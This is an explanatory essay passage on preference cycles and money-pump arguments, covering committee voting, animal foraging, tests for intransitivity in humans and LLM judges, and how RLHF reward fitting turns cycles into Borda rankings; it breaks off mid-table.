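The best-known argument against preference cycles is that a trader can repeatedly charge someone who has one and give them nothing in return. The philosopher Donald Davidson and two colleagues published the first example in 1955, and *Money-Pump Arguments* retells it. A candidate for a university job could be a full professor on \$5,000 a year (A), an associate professor on \$5,500 (B) or an assistant professor on \$6,000 (C). When the salaries differ by \$500, the candidate cares more about rank, so they prefer A to B and B to C. When the salaries differ by \$1,000, the candidate cares more about money, so they prefer C to A. This is a threshold rule like the one behind Temkin's fireplaces. The dean has already offered A, and now sells the candidate a series of swaps at \$20 each.

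| Swap | Candidate now has | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | \$0 |
| A for C | C | \$20 |
| C for B | B | \$40 |
| B for A | A | \$60 |

The dean can then offer C again. The candidate thinks each swap is worth \$20, and if \$20 were too much, a smaller fee would work. Gustafsson assumes only that anyone who prefers one thing to another would give up at least a little to get it.

The candidate could stop swapping. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, credits this reply to Frederic Schick, who pointed out in 1986 that a victim may notice the pattern and refuse to go on. But a candidate who refuses only the swap that completes the cycle has already paid \$40 and holds B, although they would rather have kept A for free. To come out ahead, they have to stop after the first swap, with C for \$20. A rule against completing cycles therefore limits the loss but doesn't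 prevent it.

Economists use the same idea to measure how inconsistent shoppers are. In an example from *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026), a shopper buys three baskets of goods at different times and prices. They pay 11 for the first basket when the second would have cost 8, 9 for the second when the third would have cost 8, and 15 for the third when the first would have cost 12. Each time they pass up a cheaper basket, which suggests that they prefer the one they buy, so the three purchases form a cycle. A trader who bought the baskets at the three lower prices for 28 and sold them to the shopper for 35 would make 7, or 20 percent of what the shopper spent. The index averages this percentage over all the cycles in a shopper's purchases. It measures a potential loss, because few shoppers ever meet a trader who could make all these trades.

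### An agent that looks ahead

The candidate in the example treats every swap as if it were the last. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that a sensible agent would look at the whole series first. Gustafsson agrees that this makes the simple version of the argument unconvincing, because it need not be irrational to lose money to someone who knows more than you.

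Suppose the candidate knows that there will be three offers, that the first two swaps are free, and that the last costs \$20. They can work backwards:

1. At the last offer they would hold B, and would pay \$20 to get A.
2. Accepting the second swap therefore means ending up with A minus \$20. They prefer C, so they would refuse it.
3. Accepting the first swap therefore means ending up with C, which they prefer to A, so they accept.

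The candidate gets C and pays nothing. However, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz showed that foresight does not protect an agent from a persistent exploiter. Suppose the dean will make exactly three offers and repeats any offer the candidate refuses. If the candidate refuses the first offer, the other two will take them to C and then to B. If they accept it, they hold C with two offers left. If they then refuse the second swap, the dean repeats it and they finish with B. If they accept it, the last offer takes them to A minus \$20, which they prefer to B. The candidate is therefore choosing at the start between A minus \$20 and B, so they make all three swaps and pay the \$20.

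This reasoning requires the candidate to predict that they would still choose rationally after making an irrational choice, which is hard to justify. Gustafsson's strongest version, the Upfront Money Pump, doesn't need that assumption. The candidate holds A, and the meeting ends as soon as they accept an offer. The dean makes these offers in order:

- keep A, but pay \$20 to end the meeting now
- swap A for B
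- swap A for C

The candidate would take C at the third offer. The second offer would therefore be a choice between B and C, and they would take B. This makes the first offer a choice between A minus \$20 and B, so they pay. They have bought a job they already had, even though they knew what was coming and nobody deceived them. The dean is selling them protection from their own later choices. If the cycle would persist under small changes in the amounts, a longer series of offers can make the candidate pay more than a million dollars.

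Gustafsson holds that preferences are irrational if they would force someone to act irrationally in even one possible situation, because whether you are rational shouldn't depend on luck. So it doesn't matter to him that few people will ever meet such a dean. He also relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that whether an option is rational at some point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there, and not on earlier plans or offers the agent has already turned down.

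### Sticking to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen rejected separability. In 1990 he described a resolute chooser, who makes a plan and carries it out even when, without the plan, they would choose something else. The candidate can plan to refuse all the dean's offers and, by following the plan, keep A without paying. The difficulty comes at the third offer, when they have to keep A although they prefer C.

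Gustafsson asks how anyone would manage this and finds something wrong with each answer.

- They could act against their preference. But if their preferences already take in everything they care about, they have no reason left to keep A.
- They could change their preferences when they make the plan, so that C no longer tempts them. This saves the money only by giving up the cycle, which is what the argument recommends.
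- They could make themselves unable to accept later offers. That would be an extra option, and the dean need not provide it.
- They could care about keeping to their plans, or about not being exploited. Gustafsson replies that having made a plan is no reason to follow it once the reasons for making it have gone, and that money already lost is a sunk cost.

Rabinowicz accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness, because it applies to individual actions and not to a whole series. He also questions whether being exploitable proves that someone is irrational. A clever bookmaker can profit from people whose present confidence differs from the confidence they expect to have later. Yet someone who expects to be drunk tonight and overconfident about driving home safely is right not to share that confidence now.

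Being resolute also doesn't determine which plan the candidate should make. They could plan to end up with C instead of A, or with B instead of C, so the cycle reappears among the plans. But a resolute candidate can avoid paying for A, which is enough to defeat the pump.

McClennen has therefore shown that a cycle alone doesn't make an agent lose money. Gustafsson shows that an agent with a cycle does lose money if it always acts on its current preference and ignores the past. He may also be right that a person would be irrational to keep A at the third offer. But that person would be \$20 better off, and anyone who builds an artificial agent can decide how it chooses.

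### A single choice with no exploiter

In 2013 Gustafsson proposed an argument that needs no trades. If the dean offers A, B and C all at once, then whichever the candidate picks, they will prefer another available option. They can't avoid this by refusing a trade or sticking to a plan.

Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, objects that a single choice can't be cyclic. If the candidate picks B from all three options, Piper argues, B is what they most prefer, and only a series of choices could reveal an inconsistency. This objection assumes that preferences are whatever choices reveal, a theory Piper has rejected elsewhere. It is also hard to reconcile with the example of the coffee drinker, who seems to have all three preferences before choosing a cup.

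Levy's better objection is that preferences between two options don't settle what someone prefers among three. Maurice can choose Rome when all three holidays are available, because nobody will think him a coward for it. Levy thinks that even people without such an excuse for their cycle may prefer one of the three options when they see them together. They may, but the coffee drinker has the same reasons when a third cup is available, because three lumps still taste better than one and two still taste the same as three.

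The single-choice argument, then, identifies a real problem for the coffee drinker. It doesn't prove that the preferences are irrational, because it relies on the premise that choosing an option is irrational whenever you prefer another available one. A defender of cycles will say that this demand is unfair when every option has a preferred alternative. The argument also leaves out the size of the loss. If the drinker only slightly prefers another cup to each one, choosing any of them does little harm.

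### Committees and the order of votes

Buchanan thought groups have no preferences of their own, so a committee can't be irrational in the way the candidate may be. It can still lose money in the same way. Suppose three members rank three plans and also consider B−, which is plan B with a fee paid to a consultant.

| Member | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, B−, C |
| 2 | C, A, B, B− |
| 3 | B, B−, C, A |

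The committee starts with plan B and votes on one change at a time. Members 1 and 2 replace B with A. Members 2 and 3 then replace A with C, and members 1 and 3 replace C with B−. The committee is back at plan B and has paid the fee, although all three members would rather have kept B for free.

Members who know the order of votes can avoid this by looking ahead, as the candidate did. A still wins the first vote, but members 1 and 2 then vote to keep it because they know C would lose to B− in the final vote. Looking ahead doesn't protect them in the upfront version, though. Suppose the committee starts with A and votes first on paying a small fee to keep A and close the discussion, then on adopting B, then on adopting C. Members 1 and 2 vote to pay because otherwise B would win, and they both prefer A with the fee to B. No member has made a mistake, yet each is worse off than if the committee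 had kept A for free.

Whoever sets the order of votes can also choose the winner without charging anyone. With the 100 annotators, the final choice depended on which pair came first, so a chair could make any of the three responses win by leaving it out of the first vote. The only response that could beat it would lose that vote.

More options can give the chair even more power. In 1976, the political scientist Richard McKelvey studied majority votes on policies that vary along several dimensions, where voters want policy as close as possible to their own ideal. He proved that there is usually no Condorcet winner, and that when there is none, a series of votes can lead from any policy to any other. The proof assumes that people vote for whichever of two policies they prefer, without looking ahead. Real committees also have rules that limit the chair.

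A person can also take on a group's preference cycle. *Money-Pump Arguments* mentions a dedicated democrat who prefers whatever the majority prefers. If the majority's preferences form a cycle, so do the democrat's, and someone can exploit the democrat. An AI agent that always does what most annotators would prefer can be exploited in the same way, even if nothing was wrong with the annotators' rankings.

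### When intransitive choices are the best ones

*Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) shows that an animal can sometimes do best by choosing intransitively, because the available foods affect what it can expect later. An option it doesn't choose now may still serve as insurance against a run of bad luck.

This can produce a cycle. Suppose an animal needs three units of food from two meals to survive, and the same foods will be available at both.

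- A gives one unit 90 percent of the time and two units 10 percent of the time.
- B gives three units 30 percent of the time and otherwise nothing.
- C gives two units 80 percent of the time and otherwise nothing.

If the animal makes the best possible choice at the second meal, its chances of survival depend on where it starts.

| Foods available | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| A and B | 37% starting with A, 51% starting with B |
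| A and C | 82% starting with A, 80% starting with C |
| B and C | 51% starting with B, 70% starting with C |

The animal should start with B rather than A, with A rather than C, and with C rather than B. A is a better first meal than C because C will still be available for the second. If A gives two units, a second helping of A is enough, and if it gives only one, C will probably supply the rest.

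Although the animal's choices form a cycle, it always prefers the plan with the higher chance of survival, and those chances form an ordinary ranking. When all three foods are available, its best plan is to start with C, then choose A if C provides food and B if it doesn't, which gives it an 86 percent chance of survival. A trader couldn't get this animal to pay for a series of trades that left it where it started, because it would compare its chances at the beginning and the end. The coffee drinker, by contrast, has preferences about the cups themselves and no further goal by which to rank them.

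McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, found a similar effect in a model of animals that maximise their rate of food intake. The food in front of an animal may soon disappear, or a better food may return, so the best choice depends on what the present options indicate about the near future. BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational* reports that the best choices are B over A, C over B and A over C for some nutritional values and some chances of foods appearing or vanishing. These models show that natural selection can favour intransitive choices, but they don't show how often it does.

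An animal's condition can create the same appearance. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* points out that the value of food depends partly on the chooser's state. If an animal is hungry in one comparison and full in another, combining its choices may produce a cycle that its preferences didn't contain at any one time. Veit notes that biologists call behaviour rational when it maximises fitness, while economists ask whether choices are consistent. The two standards don't conflict in the example of the two meals if we describe each option as a whole plan rather than as a food.

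In people, intransitive choices may be a side effect of coping with mental noise. Tsetsos (2017), in *The Dynamics of Selective Integration during Rapid Experiential Decisions*, describes a model of how people compare two streams of numbers or lengths. At each moment, the model adds the larger value to one running total in full, but first multiplies the smaller value by a number $w$ below 1. Suppose $w$ is 0.5 and there are three streams:

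| Stream | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 40 |

Each stream adds up to 150. But A is larger than B at two of the three moments, so the model gives A a total of 130 and B 105. B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. Tsetsos and colleagues (2016) found such cycles in people who compared bars of different lengths, in four experiments with 93 participants in all.

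Shrinking the smaller values loses information, but it can help if people make random errors when adding up the values. Suppose X has values of 60, 50 and 60, and Y has values of 50, 60 and 40. X's true lead is 20. After the model halves the smaller value in each pair, X leads by 40, 145 to 105. If each running total has a random error with a standard deviation of 20 added at every step, the chance of correctly choosing X rises from 66 to 79 percent.

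The method lowers accuracy when the side with the lower average wins most of the pairs. Tsetsos showed 25 people nine pairs of two-digit numbers in quick succession and asked which side had the higher average. They were right about 77 percent of the time overall, and their accuracy was 5 percentage points higher when the better side also won more of the pairs. *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* found that people with noisier decisions shrank the losing values more (a correlation above 0.43 among 144 participants). We would expect this if people adapt the method to their own noise, but a correlation can't show that doing so helped them.

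The resulting cycle still isn't worth keeping. A, B and C are equally good, so an agent loses nothing by choosing any of them, but paying to swap one for another would be a waste. Someone who could add without errors would have no reason to shrink any values, and the cycle would disappear.

### AI agents and the coherence theorems

Money pumps are a more practical concern for AI agents that buy, sell or negotiate. Schick's remedy depends on remembering earlier trades, which an agent can't do if it starts each session without a record of the last one. An exploiter could make one offer per session and repeat the series thousands of times. Developers can prevent much of the damage by keeping a log of the agent's trades and limiting what it can spend, without changing its preferences.

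A log doesn't make the agent more predictable, though. Suppose an agent compares products two at a time and keeps the winner. If its preferences form a cycle, the product it buys depends on the order of the list, so whoever arranges the list has the same power as the committee's chair. A developer who had tested the agent on every pair still couldn't predict what it would buy without knowing the list's order. This unpredictability seems a better reason to remove cycles from such agents than the risk of a money pump, because it applies to every long list and doesn't require an elaborate scheme.

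Some writers on AI safety expect advanced agents to lose their preference cycles. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, has argued that agents whose choices don't fit any utility function will give up things they want and get nothing in return, so sufficiently capable agents will look as if they maximise expected utility. People often call the results behind this view coherence theorems. In a 2023 essay, *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that no theorem shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't show that agents lose anything by violating its conditions. That claim rests on money-pump arguments, which need further assumptions such as separability.

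Thornley's main example is an agent with gaps in its preferences, like someone who can't rank two careers. The agent can avoid paying for nothing if it never chooses an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. This rule only restricts choices between options it can't rank, so the agent never has to act against a preference. Gustafsson considers a similar rule and replies that breaking it wouldn't be irrational. That may be so, but a prediction about advanced AI fails if agents can follow the rule, whether or not rationality requires them to. John Wentworth and David Lorell raise a different objection in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), that an agent with gaps misses out on gains and so has a reason to fill the gaps.

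Thornley's rule protects agents with cyclic preferences less well. In the Upfront Money Pump, it stops the agent from paying, but at the third offer the agent has to keep A although it prefers C. In other cases, every option breaks the rule. Suppose an agent has turned down A and B and now holds C, and someone offers to swap C for A minus a fee. Keeping C breaks the rule because C is worse than B, and accepting breaks it because A minus a fee is worse than A. Gustafsson's argument against cycles doesn't assume completeness, so doubts about completeness don't weaken it. The case that advanced agents will avoid cycles is therefore stronger than the case that they will rank everything, but it still depends on whether they act on each preference as it arises and whether training ever puts them in situations where a cycle would leave them worse off.

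Tests of transitivity in language models usually measure inconsistency, not loss. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, for example, takes cases where a model's first two choices imply a ranking of three options and scores whether the third choice agrees. A model could fail this test often and still refuse to pay for something it already has. A more direct test of loss would give an agent money, present the dean's three offers, and compare how much the agent pays with and without a record of earlier offers. The cause of the cycles would also matter, because if they come from random error, an exploiter can't count on the agent to accept the next trade and may end up giving the agent something it prefers for very little.

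## How to tell a structured cycle from random error

A judge with a perfect ranking of three responses will still produce cycles if some of its answers are slips. Suppose it ranks them A, B, C and gets each pair wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others. One slip, on A against C, creates a cycle in one direction, and two slips, on the other pairs, create a cycle in the opposite direction. The chance of a cycle is therefore

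$$e(1-e)^2 + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e),$$

or 9 percent if the judge is wrong 10 percent of the time. A judge that tosses coins does so 25 percent of the time, because only six of the eight possible sets of answers, which *Measurements of Rationality* lists, are transitive. A single cycle is therefore weak evidence of anything.

### Repeat the comparison

Repeating comparisons averages out independent errors. If the judge compares each pair nine times and we take the majority verdict, the chance of a cycle falls from 9 percent to less than 0.1 percent.

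It helps to repeat all three comparisons as a set and keep each round's answers together. If a judge has a ranking and slips on 10 percent of comparisons, a cycle in the first round will reappear in the second about 7 percent of the time. If the judge has cyclic preferences and slips equally often, the cycle will reappear about 73 percent of the time.

Repetition doesn't remove mistakes that a judge makes every time, such as overlooking the same false claim. Language models are especially prone to repeating mistakes at temperature zero, where they nearly always give their most likely answer. The judges in *LFQA-HP-1M* answered each question three times at that setting, and their majority verdicts had violation rates of 4.7 to 15.3 percent.

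### Swap the order

Judge models should also see each pair in both orders, and how the two verdicts are combined matters. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares two methods. One takes a verdict from each order and counts conflicting verdicts as a tie. The other averages the probabilities the model assigns to each verdict across both orders, then picks the likelier verdict. The table gives the share of sets of three answers that violated transitivity when the judges wrote out their reasoning.

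| Judge | Verdicts combined | Probabilities averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.4% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o | 2.6% | 0.7% |

Part of this improvement comes from removing ties. If A beats B, and B ties with C, the researchers count a violation unless A beats C. The first method produces many ties when a judge is sensitive to order, so some of its violations are mild, like those in the example of the thousand cups of coffee.

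GPT-4o's rate was 0.7 or 2.6 percent here but 4.7 percent in *LFQA-HP-1M*, so these rates depend on the procedure as well as the model. *LFQA-HP-1M* leaves out some sets of answers in which the first two verdicts already rule out a cycle, which raises its rates. Its results also suggest that answer order contributes to the violations. Swapping the answers made Gemini-2.5-flash and Llama-4-Scout, the two judges with more violations, almost 2 percentage points less accurate, while GPT-4o's accuracy changed by only half a point. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to newer judges.

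### Split the data

If a cycle persists after repetition and swapping, the next step is to check whether it comes from mixing different kinds of comparison. There are three obvious ways to divide the data.

- By annotator: the cycle among the 100 annotators disappears, because each has a transitive ranking.
- By criterion: a judge may be transitive on accuracy and on kindness but not on the two combined. Judging item by item reduced cycles in the checklist experiment, though it didn't eliminate them.
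- By context: people may have answered some questions at work and others at home, or with different purposes in mind.

*Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, a review of methods, warns that mixing motivations in one test can produce cycles. It recommends publishing an "intransitivity ratio" with any ranking built from paired comparisons, so readers can see how well the ranking fits the data.

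Splitting the data into smaller groups makes each group's majority noisier, which produces more accidental cycles. Anyone who tries enough ways of splitting the data will probably find one that makes a cycle disappear by luck, so it is better to choose the splits before looking at the results.

A cycle that remains after the data are split by annotator, criterion and context resembles that of Kurt, who cared only about how fruit tastes. But the data often can't be split this way, because the annotators may be anonymous, or the judge may be a single person or model whose ranking changes from one answer to the next.

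### The triangle test

It is possible to check whether changing rankings could explain a cycle without knowing who gave which answer. Suppose every answer comes from a strict, transitive ranking, and the ranking varies because annotators differ or change their minds. The limit of 200 percent on the annotators' three majorities then applies to the rates for the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". There is also a lower limit. Every ranking agrees with at least one of the statements, because rejecting all three would be a cycle in the other direction. The three rates must therefore add up to between 1 and 2:

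$$1 \leq P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) + P(C \succ A) \leq 2.$$

The 100 annotators pass, since their rates of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.54 add up to 1.94, while three rates of 0.70 fail with a sum of 2.10.

*Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* notes that, with up to five options, a mixture of transitive rankings can reproduce the choice rates if and only if every set of three options passes the test. With six or more, passing is necessary but not sufficient. The study found that people with damage to part of the frontal lobe chose inconsistently without violating transitivity.

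In a small sample, the sum of the three rates can exceed 2 by chance even if the choices come from a mixture of rankings. With 20 comparisons per pair and rates near 0.70, the sum has a standard error of about 0.18, so chance could easily explain a sum of 2.10. With 1,000 comparisons per pair, the standard error falls to about 0.025, and the same sum is strong evidence against a mixture of rankings.

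Passing the test doesn't show that anyone has transitive preferences. A person with a real cycle who slips 40 percent of the time still chooses each option over the next one in the cycle 60 percent of the time, so the three rates sum to 1.80, which is under the limit of 2. Even if nobody slips, up to half of the answers could come from a cyclic preference, provided the rest come from rankings that agree with only one of the cycle's three preferences.

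Failing the test also doesn't show that anyone made an error. If the coffee drinker always gives the same answers, each rate is 1 and the sum is 3. Maurice would also fail if he always made the same three choices between holidays, although he may have a good reason for each. The derivation also assumes that the mix of rankings is the same for every pair. If nurses compare A with B, lawyers compare B with C and teachers compare C with A, the sum can exceed 2 even though everyone has a transitive ranking.

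Errors can cause failures when they are more common on some pairs than others. Errors that are equally common on every pair move the sum towards 1.5, so they can turn a pass into a fail only by chance. Suppose everyone ranks the responses A, B, C, and annotators get the first two pairs wrong 5 percent of the time. They get A against C wrong 40 percent of the time because the difference is hard to spot side by side. The rates at which they choose A over B, B over C and C over A are then 0.95, 0.95 and 0.40, which add up to 2.30. This is the uneven attention that Xing described, and the triangle test can't distinguish it from a genuinely cyclic preference.

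### Re-examining the human evidence

Tversky tested his participants' choices for weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if someone chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they also choose A over C at least half the time. *Transitivity of preferences*, a 2011 paper by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, disputed his conclusions and argued that violating this condition doesn't imply an intransitive preference. The 100 annotators violate it, and one person whose ranking changes between sessions could too. Tversky himself had suggested that inconsistent choices might reflect "momentary fluctuation in the evaluative process".

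Regenwetter and colleagues tested a different model, in which a person always has a strict, transitive ranking but not always the same one. They found that this model was consistent with data from many of the studies designed to produce intransitive choices. A related paper, *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), recommends abandoning weak stochastic transitivity as a model of individual preference.

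Whether Tversky's most striking participant has a cycle depends on the test. By the usual standard, which counts an option as preferred if it is chosen more than half the time, this person has a clear cycle. But a ranking can agree with at most four of the five choices in that cycle, so if the choices came from a mixture of rankings, the rates of those five choices can't add up to more than 4. They add up to 4.10, but each pair came up only 20 times, so the standard error is about 0.19 and the excess could easily be chance.

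Whether someone is labeled intransitive can also depend on an informal measure. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) objected that a brain study, *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, had identified intransitive people with an index that wasn't based on any model of choice. In a commentary of the same name, they reclassified the study's participants using weak stochastic transitivity and the model of changing rankings.

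Others still see evidence for Tversky's explanation. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of his gambling task. They fitted a simplified version of his model, in which people compare options one attribute at a time, and it described most participants' choices very well. Many violated weak stochastic transitivity in ways the model predicted. A mixture of rankings could often fit the same choices but, unlike Tversky's model, it doesn't predict the direction of a cycle.

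The re-analysis shows that changing rankings could account for much of the evidence, but it doesn't rule out cyclic preferences, because the triangle test can pass people who sometimes have them. The test also ignores which answers a person gave together. Someone whose ranking changes from week to week should rarely produce a cycle within one session, while someone with a cyclic preference should produce the same cycle repeatedly. Studies that record complete sets of answers can look for this difference.

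### Several rankings in one language model

Chawla and colleagues applied similar reasoning to language models. They asked seven models to resolve dilemmas about a runaway car, compare city populations, choose the funnier of two jokes, and say which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life. The car dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. Each task had 50 items, or 1,225 pairs, and the models saw every pair in four wordings and both orders.

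The test was strong stochastic transitivity. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the rate at which A beats C must be at least as high as the larger of those two rates. Suppose A beats B 70 percent of the time and B beats C 80 percent of the time. A must beat C at least 80 percent of the time. If A beats C only 60 percent of the time, the rates violate the condition by 20 percentage points, but they still rank A first, B second and C third, so a violation is weaker evidence than a cycle.

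Any model that gives each item a fixed score and adds independent noise satisfies the condition. Chawla and colleagues call these "random utility models" and conclude that none of them can explain the choices. Economists and psychologists often use that term more broadly, to include models in which the scores change. The result doesn't rule out models with changing scores, and Chawla and colleagues' own explanation is one of these.

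They sorted the items by Borda score (the average share of comparisons an item wins) and measured the average shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity. To allow for sampling noise, they compared this with the shortfall in 1,000 simulated datasets in which only the gap between two items' Borda scores affected the result. The models' shortfalls were nearly always larger than the simulated ones. With the wording and order fixed, the typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

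They then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})\right].$$

For each answer, the language model uses ranking $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. With probability $\alpha_k$, it then chooses by coin toss; otherwise, it follows a Bradley–Terry model in which item $i$ has score $\theta_{ik}$. The coin toss allows for language models whose output states that the choice is random, as happens with some in hard moral cases.

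The next table shows the effective number of rankings, a count that gives less weight to rare rankings. Two equally common rankings count as 2, while two rankings used 90 and 10 percent of the time count as about 1.4. An asterisk marks fits that the researchers flagged as unreliable.

| Who chose | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | Cities | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
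| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |
| People | 2.6 | | | |

A mixture has more adjustable numbers than a single ranking, so it will usually fit the same data better. Chawla and colleagues therefore hid all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the models to the rest, predicted the hidden results, and repeated this for each fifth. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking, with or without coin tosses. The mixture improved predictions most on moral dilemmas and half-lives and made little or no difference on jokes and cities.

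This is good evidence that one set of scores is too simple, but weaker evidence that the models contain these rankings. The mixture found about three rankings or more in three models on the cities task, yet it barely improved predictions there. The method also became less reliable in tests on artificial data with five rankings, so the figures close to 5 are doubtful. Gemma 4 31B has a single ranking on the moral dilemmas but still exceeded the simulated shortfall by 3.3 percentage points. Several rankings can't explain that excess, so something else must, such as uneven errors or a flaw in the simulated comparison. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate several rankings from noise that is correlated across comparisons. The triangle test would be a useful further check, because any mixture of this kind must pass it.

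For people, the moral dilemmas produced three components.

- The largest, with 59 percent of comparisons, protected children and pregnant women and sacrificed executives and criminals.
- Another 26 percent protected law-abiding, high-status people, such as doctors and executives, at the expense of children and pregnant women.
- The remaining 15 percent followed a ranking unrelated to Gemma 4 31B's.

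Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembled the largest human component (rank correlation of 0.68). The percentages are shares of comparisons, so they don't show that 59 percent of people hold the first view. One person could protect a child in one dilemma and a doctor in the next.

Factual questions also produced several rankings. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city by population, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its most common one. These rankings can't all be right, and Chawla and colleagues call the pattern "structured confusion". In the moral dilemmas, they interpret the same statistical pattern as a plurality of values. That may be correct, but the mixture model can't establish it, because a language model that doesn't know the facts can also produce a stable, predictable cycle made entirely of transitive rankings.

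### When disagreement is an error

Whether disagreement counts as error depends partly on why developers asked for the judgments. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. As an extension of the developers, annotators apply the developers' views to cases the developers have no time to judge. As evidence, their judgments help establish a fact, which may be what the public thinks. As an authority, annotators represent the public and have some right to decide how the system behaves.

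Suppose the 100 annotators had produced their cycle in answer to each of these questions.

| Question | Role | What the disagreement means |
|---|---|---|
| Which response best fits company policy? | Extension | Some annotators misread the policy, or it is unclear |
| Which response is more accurate? | Evidence about a fact | Some annotators are wrong |
| Which response do you find less offensive? | Evidence about public opinion | People differ, and the cycle describes how |
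| Which response should the system give? | Authority | People differ, and a fair rule has to settle it |

For the first two questions, it makes sense to treat disagreement as noise and look for the correct answer. Coyne thinks a simple majority verdict may be defensible for facts, because a large majority is very likely to be right if each annotator is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent. This reasoning helps little with a cycle, where at least one of the three majorities must be wrong. More annotators, or better qualified ones, would be a sensible remedy.

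For public opinion, Coyne recommends keeping the percentages, because developers want to know how views are spread. Agreement between annotators is then a bad test of quality. Removing annotators until the rest agreed would also remove the cycle, but would give the developer a less accurate picture of the public.

The strongest reason to leave a cycle uncorrected is that the people who produced it had the authority to decide the question. Coyne argues that a lone annotator has no such authority. A group can acquire it only if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the developers have agreed to be bound by their decisions. Contractors hired for speed and low cost don't meet these conditions, even if they were all careful and sincere, though a cycle in their judgments may still be evidence that the public is divided.

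The roles can also differ within one task. Coyne advises developers to separate the qualities they ask about and choose a role for each. For the chatbot's answers about a business plan, judgments of accuracy should serve as evidence, while a representative group could decide how to balance honesty and kindness. A cycle in the accuracy judgments would then give developers a reason to check the facts, whereas a cycle in the group's overall choices would give them a reason to find a fair way to decide.

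Extension doesn't make every cycle an error, because the policy itself may produce a cycle. The chatbot that could reveal a secret to prevent an injury but not to save money followed its rules correctly in all three cases. Annotators who apply such a policy faithfully will reproduce its cycle, and their agreement would suggest that the cycle isn't noise.

Judge models can fill the first two roles but cannot legitimately fill the third, because nobody chose them to represent the public. If a judge model uses several moral rankings, those rankings matter only as evidence of how people disagree, and that evidence can be poor. For example, Gemma 3 12B had about two rankings on the moral dilemmas, and neither matched either of the two main human rankings.

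## Which ranking rule training puts in place of a cycle

Preference training usually replaces a cycle with a ranking before anyone has asked what caused the cycle, because fitting rewards to the annotators' choices ranks the options. The method is closest to the Borda count among aggregation rules, even if the developer never meant to use one.

### Why fitted rewards follow Borda scores

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that fitting Bradley–Terry rewards to many people's pooled choices ranks the responses by Borda score, the average share of comparisons each one wins. Zermelo, and later Bradley and Terry, had found the same equation, but they assumed that the choices fit the model. The 2023 result holds even when the choices form a cycle.

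Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Draw two responses $y$ and $z$ independently from the pool used for comparisons, and let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of annotators who prefer $y$. The fitted rewards minimise the average penalty

$$L(r) = -\mathbb{E}_{y,z}\big[P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big].$$

At the minimum, a tiny change to one response's reward leaves the penalty unchanged. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for every response $y$,

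$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big].$$

The left side is the share of comparisons the model predicts $y$ will win, and the right side is the share it actually wins, which is its Borda score. The predicted share rises with $y$'s reward, so a response with a higher Borda score than another must also have a higher reward.

The proof assumes that we know the annotators' preferences for every pair and that each response can have any reward. It also assumes that the penalty has a minimum. If one response won every comparison, raising its reward would always lower the penalty, so Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small extra penalty for large rewards.

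Real training meets these conditions only roughly. Developers collect few comparisons per prompt, and a reward model scores all responses with the same parameters, so changing one reward changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a reward model that just adds up weighted features can't reproduce the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues describe a worse failure, in which such a model can rank one response below another even if every annotator prefers the first. The Borda result is therefore a good guide to which ranking the training objective favours, but a particular reward model may not produce that ranking.

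### What happens to the 100 annotators

In the example of the 100 annotators, 60 prefer A to B, 80 prefer B to C and 54 prefer C to A. If developers sample the three pairs equally, B wins 60 percent of its comparisons on average, A wins 53 percent and C wins 37 percent. The best-fitting rewards are about 0.27 for B, 0.08 for A and −0.36 for C.

| Comparison | Annotators | Fitted model |
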